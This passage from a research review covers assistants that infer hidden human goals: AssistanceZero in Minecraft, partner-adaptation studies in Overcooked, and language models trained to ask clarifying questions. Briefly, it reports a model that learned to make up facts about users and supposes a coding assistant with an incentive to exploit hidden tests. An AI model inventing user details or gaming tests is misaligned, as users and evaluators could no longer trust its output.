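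The fourth part keeps the goal probabilities $b$ close to $b_{\text{old}}$, the probabilities the network gave when it played the game. Without this part, the network tended to fit its predictions to the houses it had seen most recently, and in a smaller comparison the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%. Memory made a larger difference, since an assistant without it built −0.6% of the house, meaning that its mistakes outweighed its correct blocks.

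Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time, from one noisy signal. When they also trained PPO to predict the house, the best version built 2.8% of it, compared with 7.2% without that training, which suggests that prediction alone isn't enough. AssistanceZero also uses its predictions to plan. It trained for about 8.2 million steps and PPO for 4.9 million, so the comparison between them isn't quite even, but PPO had learned to stand still and was unlikely to improve much with more training.

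The search matters mainly during training. Choosing actions directly from the trained policy gave the same results as searching before each action, because the policy had learned to imitate the search. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues accept that the method performs well but note that nobody has proved it finds the best assistant.

### Eight models of a person

So far, the assistant had trained with a single model that imitated human players. To find out which kind of human model makes the best training partner, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as the assistant. They compared eight models in three groups.

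Two models learn to build the house for as much reward as possible without using the recordings, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates the noisily rational person in the theory. Three use behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action. One is trained on the games played alone, one on the games with an assistant, and one on both. The last three use piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward with one of the behaviour cloning networks as its policy.

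The table gives two measures of fit. Prediction error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the action a person took. An error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and an error of 12 to less than 1 in 100,000. The other columns show how much of a house each model completed alone.

| Human model | Error, people alone | Error, people with an assistant | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
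|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, games with an assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, games with an assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
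| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models build more than three times as fast as people at first, using actions that people rarely choose. An assistant that practises with them learns to use clues that a person won't give. The imitation models predict people best but build only about half as much in ten minutes, probably because their errors accumulate. One odd move leads to a situation that no recorded player was in, where the next prediction is even worse.

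piKL predicts people almost as well as imitation does and builds at nearly their pace. The constant $c$ in the search score controls the balance. A higher value keeps the search closer to the imitation network, and a lower one lets it chase more reward. At $c$ = 10 the model finished 60% of a house in five minutes, at 50 it finished 36%, and people finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30, which gave 44%. They picked the setting partly because it matched the human pace, so the match is not independent evidence that the model is realistic.

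piKL also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so the simulated person is close to the theory's case of someone who builds as if alone. It doesn't plan to teach the assistant, or to leave work for it, except to the extent that the recorded players did.

### Swapping partners

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight, in 100 games per pairing. In most pairings, the simulated person completed at least as much of the house as when alone, with fewer actions. Assistants trained with piKL did best, and those trained with the two reward-maximizing models did worst. The later tests used the assistant trained with piKL on all the games.

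Six of the eight models learned from the same five people, so an assistant could do well with all of these models and still fail with someone who builds in a different style. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not try the weaker assistants with people, so the evidence that a better human model makes an assistant more helpful to people comes from simulations.

### Comparison with imitation

Most AI assistants start by imitating people, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two that do too. The first resembles the autocomplete in a code editor. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without itself seeing the blueprint, and it acts mainly when it is confident. The second was made by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the first assistant's network further to copy the experienced player who had assisted people in the recordings. The researchers tried 540 combinations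 of training settings for this second assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 65 actions, or 27%. The assistant built a similar share of the house, 26%, so its help caused little extra work.

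This comparison favours AssistanceZero in two ways. It was tested with the same simulated person it had trained with, so only the houses were new to it. The SFT assistant had only nine games of human assistance to copy, so its poor result may reflect a shortage of examples as much as a weakness of imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF partly because raters would have had to judge single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, which are hard to rate in isolation.

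### The study with people

Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each built a different house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. None of the assistants, including the human one, had seen any of the houses before. Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions across participants because people get faster at a house they have built before. They told participants nothing about the assistants, including whether they differed.

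| Assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). To keep up with the game, the assistant ran only 20 rounds of search per action.

The participants were most impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one recorded game, the assistant built the stone walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. It did this without a rule to obey corrections. A person would be unlikely to break that block if the walls were meant to be that high, so the assistant lowered the probability it assigned to stone along the whole top row. Because a single correction can fix many mistakes, acting first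 is less risky than it would be if the person had to undo every block.

In other games, the assistant digs out the inside of a foundation after watching the person outline it, or sees the start of a roof and continues it while the person works elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues chose these examples to show what the assistant can do, and don't report how often it behaves this way. They also say that it understands pragmatic communication, but the foundation example isn't conclusive evidence of this, since someone building alone might also start with an outline.

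### New houses and new people

The study gives strong evidence that the assistant can help build houses it has never seen. It did so both in simulation and with people, and there were far too many possible houses for it to have memorised them. But the houses all came from the same collection, used the same ten block types and measured at most 9 × 8 × 8 blocks, so the study doesn't show that the assistant could help build other things, such as a bridge or a ship.

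The result is encouraging but less certain for people whose games weren't used in training. The paper describes the five recorded players and the sixteen participants as separate groups and mentions no overlap. If there was none, 18 recorded games were enough to train an assistant that was useful to new people on average. That is a small amount of human data, and results from LILA's two-goal game had given little reason to expect success on a task this large.

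Sixteen participants are too few to show which kinds of people the assistant fails to help. Each had a different house, so a poor result could be due to a difficult house rather than an unusual builder. The participants were also easy to help in some ways. They had an exact blueprint and had already built the house at least once, so they knew what they wanted and rarely had reason to change their minds. The theory suggests that people who are still working out what they like are much harder to assist.

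The company Gensyn has released a public, open-source version called BlockAssist. According to its announcement, *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant follows the AssistanceZero setup but starts with only basic knowledge of the game's commands. After each finished game, the software trains an updated assistant on the recording. BlockAssist can therefore adapt to its user's habits from one game to the next, unlike the assistant in the study, whose weights were fixed. The announcement gives no measurements of how much BlockAssist helps.

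### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues end by outlining how to train a chatbot the same way. Messages would replace blocks, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which knows the task, would judge the finished conversation. If a coding assistant's goal were to pass a set of tests, some hidden from the user as well, the assistant would have an incentive to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

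Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. A house can be divided into 1,100 locations with ten options each, and a player's next action comes from a fixed list, but a request such as "make the report clearer" can't be broken down that way, and there is no list of everything the user might say next.

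Newer systems keep the hidden goal but replace the network's fixed list of predictions. REVOIR has a language model write out a few possible meanings. *MindZero*, which works in a much smaller building game, generates its guesses from scratch at every step. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an assistant that adds, revises and removes candidate goals after each round of conversation. The assistant weighs the candidates by repeatedly prompting a language model to choose which of two sets of goals better fits what the user has said.

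Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested how well 14 language models can identify a hidden goal, as distinct from carrying it out. A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as wanting something to keep a child busy, when the real task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The model can ask questions until it decides to start work. After each turn, the researchers have it rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, which serves the same purpose as reading AssistanceZero's goal output.

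By the time they started work, the models ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks. Guessing would be right 7% of the time, and people in the same position reached 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best single result, 61% on coding, but no model averaged above 40% across the three areas.

GPT-5.4 usually started work within about two turns, whatever the task. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to eight turns to start and still often chose wrongly, so asking more questions isn't enough if the model uses the answers poorly. Dai and colleagues improved the small model with further training, but it still did worse than people. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning might raise the scores, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that it made models ask fewer questions.

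Other researchers have tried to make a language model helpful without identifying the person's goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea of empowerment to a coding assistant. They take a program that a person wrote, pick a random point in it, and find the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. The assistant learns to suggest only that stretch, so it fills in the routine code and stops where the programmer has a choice to make.

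In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer. The autocomplete assistant in Minecraft also acted mainly when it was confident, yet it built only 2% of the house. This difference may arise because programs contain more routine stretches than houses do. The coding assistant also leaves the important decisions to the programmer, while AssistanceZero tries to work out what the person would decide and can then do more of the work.

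## Experiments with unfamiliar partners in a cooperative cooking game

Woodward and colleagues proposed training an assistant with many partners because their assistants had picked up the habits of a single partner. Most tests of that idea use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a test for AI agents. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points.

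The five standard kitchens each make a different kind of teamwork necessary:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Coordination Ring, they walk around a central counter and need to choose the same direction.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate work area and is closer to different things.
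- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

Both cooks know from the start that the goal is to deliver as many soups as possible, and both can see the whole kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the only difficulty is therefore how the partner behaves. The game tests whether the AI cook can work out how its partner plays and adapt, but not whether it can learn a person's goal, since it already knows the goal.

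### Practising with copies and with populations

A chess agent can train against copies of itself, because an opponent's mistakes only help it. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent didn't expect it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the most efficient plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the agent delivers a finished soup, but the person goes for a plate instead. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will turn around, so it heads for a plate too, and nobody fills the pot.

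Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two imitation programs on separate halves of the recordings. One became a training partner, and the other stood in for a person during tests. Agents trained only with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a simple imitation program. An agent trained with the first imitation program did much better with the stand-in. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, but the advantage was smaller and statistically significant in only some kitchens. The stand-in may have exaggerated the advantage because it had learned from the same kind of recordings as the training partner.

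That agent was still easy to confuse. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, both it and the self-trained agents often stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion when a human partner left plates on several counters.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the imitation program with a population of agents. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved a version of each at the start of training, halfway through and at the end. Agents that train separately settle on different conventions, and the earlier versions play less well. The researchers then trained a new agent with all 96 versions, whose weights stayed fixed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

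The saved versions were essential. The table gives the average number of soups per game when the final agent played with partners it hadn't trained with.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all saved versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation stand-in | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-trained agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The agent therefore needed practice with poor cooks as well as with partners who had 32 different sets of habits. Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with agents from every training method. The population-trained agent scored significantly higher than agents trained with copies of themselves, with each other or with a program that imitated people, and people preferred it to all of them.

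The imitation program in that comparison learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen. So the study doesn't show that a population is better than a good human model, such as the one Laidlaw and colleagues built by combining imitation with search.

### New kitchens and awkward partners

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers have used *Overcooked* to study unfamiliar partners, and that almost all of them train and test agents in the same kitchen. To vary both partners and kitchens, Zhang and colleagues train the partners across randomly generated kitchens, save them at three stages of skill, and then train the final agent with these partners in more generated kitchens.

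The agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Training maximizes

$$J - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over all partners and kitchens, $z_t$ is the agent's memory of the game, $a_t$ is its own action and λ sets the weight of the prediction. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner.

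In one example, the agent is carrying an onion, the upper pot needs one more, and the nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to fill the nearer pot, since the partner will probably bring the next onion. With a weak partner, it walks to the upper pot to make sure at least one soup gets cooked. Zhang and colleagues could read the partner's skill from the agent's memory, but they note that the memory doesn't capture what a particular partner intends to do.

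When paired with simulated partners that imitated human players, this agent scored higher on average than agents trained in each of the five standard kitchens, even though it had never seen those kitchens.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, leave the kitchen alone and make the partners awkward. They penalize a training partner for coming close to a chosen state $\tilde{s}$, such as standing in a certain spot with an onion:

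$$\tilde{R} = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner is still rewarded for delivering soup, so it learns a detour around the penalized state. The main agent receives the ordinary reward and isn't told which state its partner is avoiding. It spends half of its training with such partners and half with copies of itself. A partner that avoided an essential step, such as picking up a plate, would be useless, so the method gradually stops choosing states that lower the expected score too much when avoided.

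Kang and colleagues tested each agent with others that the same method had trained separately. The table shows average points per game.

| Kitchen | Trained with copies: own copy | Trained with copies: stranger | Population of saved versions: stranger | State blocking: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
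| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 479 | 493 |

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the self-trained agents scored almost as well after switching partners and did as well as any other method, probably because each cook can work in a separate area. State blocking did best in the other kitchens. The scores also depend on how well the unfamiliar partners cook, and Kang and colleagues helped their method by choosing the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen.

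### Recognising how the partner plays

The agents described so far learn one policy that has to suit everyone. TALENTS, the method of Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, sorts partners into styles and switches its response during the game:

1. A network watches recorded games between artificial agents, compresses each stretch of play into a few numbers and learns to predict the player's next actions from them.
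2. A clustering program groups these numbers into styles.
3. The agent trains with partners generated from each style and is told which style it is facing.
4. In a real game, every style predicts the partner's next action, and the agent responds to the style that has predicted best.

The agent keeps a weight $w_c$ for each of the $K$ styles. If style $c$ gave the partner's action a probability of $p_c$, the update is

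$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c\, p_c^{\,\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With η = 1 and α = 0, this is the Bayesian update from the assistance game, with styles in place of goals. The second step shares a fraction α of the weight equally among the styles, so the agent never rules one out when α is above 0. In one kitchen the program found 11 styles, so with the published setting of α = 0.4, each style always keeps at least 3.6% of the weight. This sharing helps the agent adapt when people change how they play. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without sharing kept playing as if it were still with the first partner and scored lower.

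Li and colleagues used a harder version of the game with two recipes and orders that expire. They compared TALENTS with an agent that also trained with generated partners but didn't identify styles, and with an agent that trained directly with the population. The table shows average scores with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | Generated partners, no styles | Population only |
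|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

In Forced Coordination, the simplest method did significantly better than both others. The longer paper on TALENTS, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), found that the same method came first with three different training populations. The paper attributes this to the many generated partners that are ineffective. In this kitchen, an agent with an ineffective partner gets almost no reward, so it learns little about cooking. The training procedure made this worse by choosing such partners more often. State blocking, which avoids creating ineffective partners, did well in the version of this kitchen used to test it.

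In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without using a list of styles. The training data are recorded games between 36 artificial partners and agents trained to play well with each of them. Many of the partners have private preferences, such as avoiding dishes, an approach taken from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). The transformer receives several games with one partner and a situation drawn separately from the recordings, and learns to predict what that partner's trained teammate would do in that situation.

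CooT starts with an empty record for each new partner. It adds each finished game to the record and keeps only the last five, while its weights stay fixed. With artificial partners, its score rose over the first 15 games, and it recovered within six games after a sudden change of partner. It did worse with a record longer than five games, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information.

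CooT's advantage depended on the kitchen. In Coordination Ring, it earned 38 points per game and two population-trained agents earned 40 and 41, a difference within the variation between training runs. When the same kitchen offered several recipes, CooT earned 46 points and the next best agent earned 30.

### The same methods with people

All four teams also tested their agents with people who had taken no part in training.

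| Study | People | What each person played | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Six games of 200 steps in one of two kitchens, each with a different agent | Significantly higher score than five earlier methods |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 35 one-minute games, covering seven agents in five kitchens | 2.9 soups per game, against 1.2 to 2.6 for five earlier methods |
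| Li and colleagues | 119 | Three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, each with a different agent | Significantly higher score than both comparison agents |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 32 games in Coordination Ring, eight in a row with each of four agents | 63.5 points per game, against 40.5 to 53.0 |

In each study, the new method performed best. But each team designed its own test, and none compared its method with any of the other three, so the results don't show which of the four works best.

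Li and colleagues excluded inactive players, and their published statistics imply that the score comparison used about 86 of the 119 people. The comparison also pooled scores across kitchens, so TALENTS may have lost in the Forced Coordination kitchen with people too. In the study by Wang and colleagues, half of the participants chose CooT as their best partner, but it outscored the next agent by 10.5 points, only slightly more than the reported spread of 9.5 in its own score.

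Scores with artificial partners poorly predicted how the other agents ranked with people. Kang and colleagues included E3T, an earlier method in which the agent trains with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random. With unfamiliar artificial partners, E3T averaged 126 points across the five kitchens, while the population method of Strouse and colleagues averaged 224. With people, E3T delivered 2.6 soups per game, the population method delivered 1.4, and agents trained with copies of themselves delivered 1.2.

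State blocking builds on E3T, so this comparison also indicates how much the awkward partners add. Adding them more than doubled the score with unfamiliar artificial partners, from 126 to 279, but raised deliveries with people by only about a tenth. Part of the benefit may not show up because one-minute games allow few deliveries.

The ranking of methods also changed between artificial and human partners in the study by Wang and colleagues. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, an agent trained with partners who had private preferences earned 41 points with artificial partners, while a simple imitation agent earned 26. With people, the imitation agent earned 51 and the other agent 40.5. CooT had no advantage with artificial partners in that kitchen but came first with people. Tests with artificial partners can therefore make a method look either better or worse than it is.

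### What a population would have to vary

These experiments partly support Woodward and colleagues' proposal. Agents that practise with varied partners usually cope better with unfamiliar ones than agents that have learned only their own habits, and the study with 114 people found this for human partners too. Kang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their test, which suggests that the benefit depends on how researchers build the population of practice partners. Theirs had 30 partners, about a third as many as the original.

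More variety among training partners doesn't guarantee a better agent. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents a method that builds partners with deliberately incompatible conventions. In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one to beat players' average score with an expert human partner. Zhang and colleagues later measured how differently the partners in each population act in the same situations. On a scale where 0 means they all act alike, this method's partners scored 0.43 and Zhang's scored 0.30, yet Zhang's agent did better with people. Zhang's agent had also practised in many kitchens and learned to predict its partner, so variety among partners was only one of several differences. The failure in Forced Coordination suggests that partners must also be competent enough for the agent to learn the task.

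An assistant that doesn't know the goal can also work toward the wrong one. In the fruit game of Woodward and colleagues, an assistant that misread the person collected fruit that lost points, whereas an *Overcooked* agent that misjudges its partner still makes soup that counts. The cooking agents can't ask questions, and they have no reason to, because they already know everything the person knows about the reward. Most people played each agent only once or a few times, for a few minutes at most, which left little time for a preference to emerge or change.

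*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although this takes more steps. An agent spoils the plan if its training partners varied in habits and skill but all wanted to make onion soup.

Later experiments come closer to testing whether an agent can learn a hidden goal, but they don't quite do so. The cooks in *NestRL* (2026) have to settle on one of several recipes, but they share all rewards, so neither has a private preference for the other to discover. Some of CooT's partners do have private preferences, but Wang and colleagues scored the team on the soups it delivered, whether or not the partner got what they preferred.

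The partners used to train an assistant would have to vary in what they want independently of how they behave. If everyone who wanted tomato soup also moved slowly, the assistant could learn to treat slowness as a sign of wanting tomato soup, and then misread a slow person who wanted onion soup. A direct test would give each new participant a private recipe, count only the soups that match it, and let the agent ask questions.

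## Language models trained to ask questions in simulated conversations

Unlike the cooking agents, a language model can ask questions in ordinary words, but its usual training does little to reward it for asking.

If a trainer scores only the kitchen robot's first move, bringing lemons still earns 0.4 on average, while asking a question earns -0.2 because it brings no fruit and carries a 0.2 penalty. If the trainer also scores what the robot does with the answer, asking earns 0.8 because the robot then brings the right fruit every time. The robot therefore learns to ask instead of guess only when its score includes what it does after the answer.

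Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, that rating one reply at a time teaches chatbots to guess (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*). Scoring each reply separately and adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that writes a good introduction and a good list of conclusions, but the two don't fit together as an article.

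### Scoring a question by where it leads

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on the conversations that revealed most about the user. GPT-4 reads a description of an invented person, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn, and writes an ideal reply to that person's request. Another model plays the person. The model in training, Mistral-7B, sees only the request and can ask up to three questions.

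The model holds ten such conversations for each combination of person and request. From each ten, the trainer keeps the conversation that makes the original model most likely to give the ideal reply, then fine-tunes the original model on the kept conversations. The resulting model produces the conversations for the next round.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final replies to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. When the original model wrote the final replies from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and later fell back to 50%, so much of the improvement came from learning to use the answers rather than from asking better questions.

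When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on its questions, it lost the ability to answer and only asked more questions. They prevented this by including the model's own final replies in the training data. When they included GPT-4's ideal replies instead, the model learned to make up facts about the user, because those replies mentioned details that had not come up in the conversation.

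Zhang and colleagues instead consider several users who send the same words but mean different things. Suppose half of the people who ask about "football" mean soccer and the other half mean American football. An answer about either sport satisfies only half of them, so the model can satisfy everyone by first asking which sport they mean. The training method ranks each possible reply by the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages pointless questions.

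A Llama-3-8B model that always asked one question scored 36.5 out of 100 after training on these rankings. It scored 30.9 when the rankings came from a standard reward model, which had learned from ratings of single replies. Deciding when to ask was harder. A Llama-2-7B model that could either ask or answer directly scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing at random with the same share of direct answers.

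### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu and colleagues extend the idea to longer conversations and to tasks such as writing and coding. Their method, CollabLLM, scores a reply in four steps:

1. The model in training writes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular finished article, and continues the conversation with the model for up to two more turns. They do this three times, since a user could react in different ways.
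3. The trainer scores each of the three conversations as a whole.
4. The average of these scores becomes the reward for the reply in step 1.

In symbols, the reward for reply $m_j$ at turn $j$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(t_{1:j},\, t_{j+1:K} \mid g)\right]$$

where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t_{j+1:K}$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the hidden goal. The score of a whole conversation has three parts:

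$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + E$$

$S$ measures success at the task, for example whether a program passes its tests. $E$ is another language model's rating of engagement, from 0 to 1. The middle term penalizes length, where $n$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). For coding, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens.

The simulated user has instructions to start with vague requests, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes, so a model won't get a complete specification by waiting for one.

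In the most thoroughly tested version, the trainer compares pairs of replies to the same message and uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the higher-scoring reply in each pair more probable relative to the other.

### A question that pays off two turns later

One of the paper's examples shows how the scoring changes what the model learns. A simulated user asks for a function that uses NLTK, a Python toolkit, to tokenize a text file, which means splitting the text into units such as words. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, immediately writes a program that also converts everything to lowercase and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user asked for. The user later objects, but the final program still leaves out the common words and is wrong.

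CollabLLM first asks about the choice of tokenizer, how to handle errors and whether the toolkit is installed. Its final program passes every test, and the conversation is shorter. Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways:

| What the trainer scores | Immediate program | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply | Higher | Lower |
| Task success so far | 0, because the program is wrong | 0, because there is no program yet |
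| Success, length and engagement so far | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| The same three, after two more turns | Much lower | Much higher |

The trainer therefore needs to measure the right things and avoid measuring them too early. In a separate comparison on document writing, models trained on immediate scores did worse than models trained on scores from simulated continuations, even when the immediate score had the same three parts.

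The gains with simulated users were consistent but modest in absolute terms. The table compares CollabLLM with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

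Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model. They also report a 46.3% gain in "interactivity". The second gain is weaker evidence of helpfulness, because the language model that rates interactivity is instructed to give full marks for asking all relevant questions, and training had already rewarded engagement.

CollabLLM also asked more unnecessary questions. After training on coding conversations, it was tested on Abg-CoQA, which mixes ambiguous and clear questions about a passage. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. If an unnecessary question is as bad as a missing one, the training helps only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

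### CollabLLM with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, in a conversation of at least eight turns. Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of those who used CollabLLM rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of those who used the original.

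CollabLLM also took 15.6% less time than the prompted model. Together, the two figures imply that telling the original model to ask questions made the work about 6% slower. One participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions, and another wrote that CollabLLM also "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". The paper doesn't count such complaints, so it is unclear how common they were.

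The study is more realistic than the simulations in that participants started with only a rough idea of what they wanted, whereas the simulated user had a finished document to aim for. But each person used only one assistant and rated their own document, so differences between the people may explain some of the difference between assistants. Participants also had to complete at least eight turns, and the time saved could be different for people who can stop whenever they like.

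### Giving credit to a single question

Simulating several continuations for every reply takes a lot of computation. Many later methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs only complete conversations. The model holds several conversations about the same task, and the trainer compares their scores:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the score of conversation $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. If $A_i$ is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that conversation more likely. The drawback, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every User Says It All*, is that a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search in the same conversation.

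*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of dividing credit among the turns of a conversation. Its eight simulated tasks include planning a trip around a user's preferences and guessing what the user is thinking of. Each turn that makes progress earns a reward. One way to score the whole conversation is to add up these rewards, and another is to discount later ones, as the assistance game does. With a discount factor of 0.8, progress on the second turn counts for 0.8 and the same progress on the fourth turn for only 0.51, which discourages the model from dragging out its questions. How the whole conversation was scored mattered more than how credit was divided among its turns. The models also needed example conversations to imitate before reinforcement learning could improve them much.

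*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model directly for the questions it asks. The model writes its private reasoning and its question in separate marked fields. It earns one reward for using the fields correctly and another from a language model that rates the question for relevance, clarity, specificity and similar qualities. The training data contain about 25,000 invented conversations about bookings in which the assistant has to clear up an ambiguity.

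With a simulated user, the trained 7-billion-parameter model completed 46% of its tasks, compared with 26% before training, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. But the judge's ratings may not explain the improvement. A model trained with DPO on successful conversations and failed ones without clarification reached 45.7%, and the gap between the two models is well within the variation between runs.

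SpeakRL's reward doesn't discourage unnecessary questions, and a model loses part of the format reward if it reasons and then asks nothing. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that this could lead to long or repetitive questioning in other settings. They also trained and tested on the same part of the underlying dataset, and by default Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, rated the questions and played the user. Their results therefore don't show how the assistant would do with a different user.

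### Rewarding what the reply adds

A question can sound sensible and still draw out nothing useful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, therefore score a question by how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, compares how probable the correct answer $y^*$ is with and without the reply $u_t$ in the conversation $h_t$:

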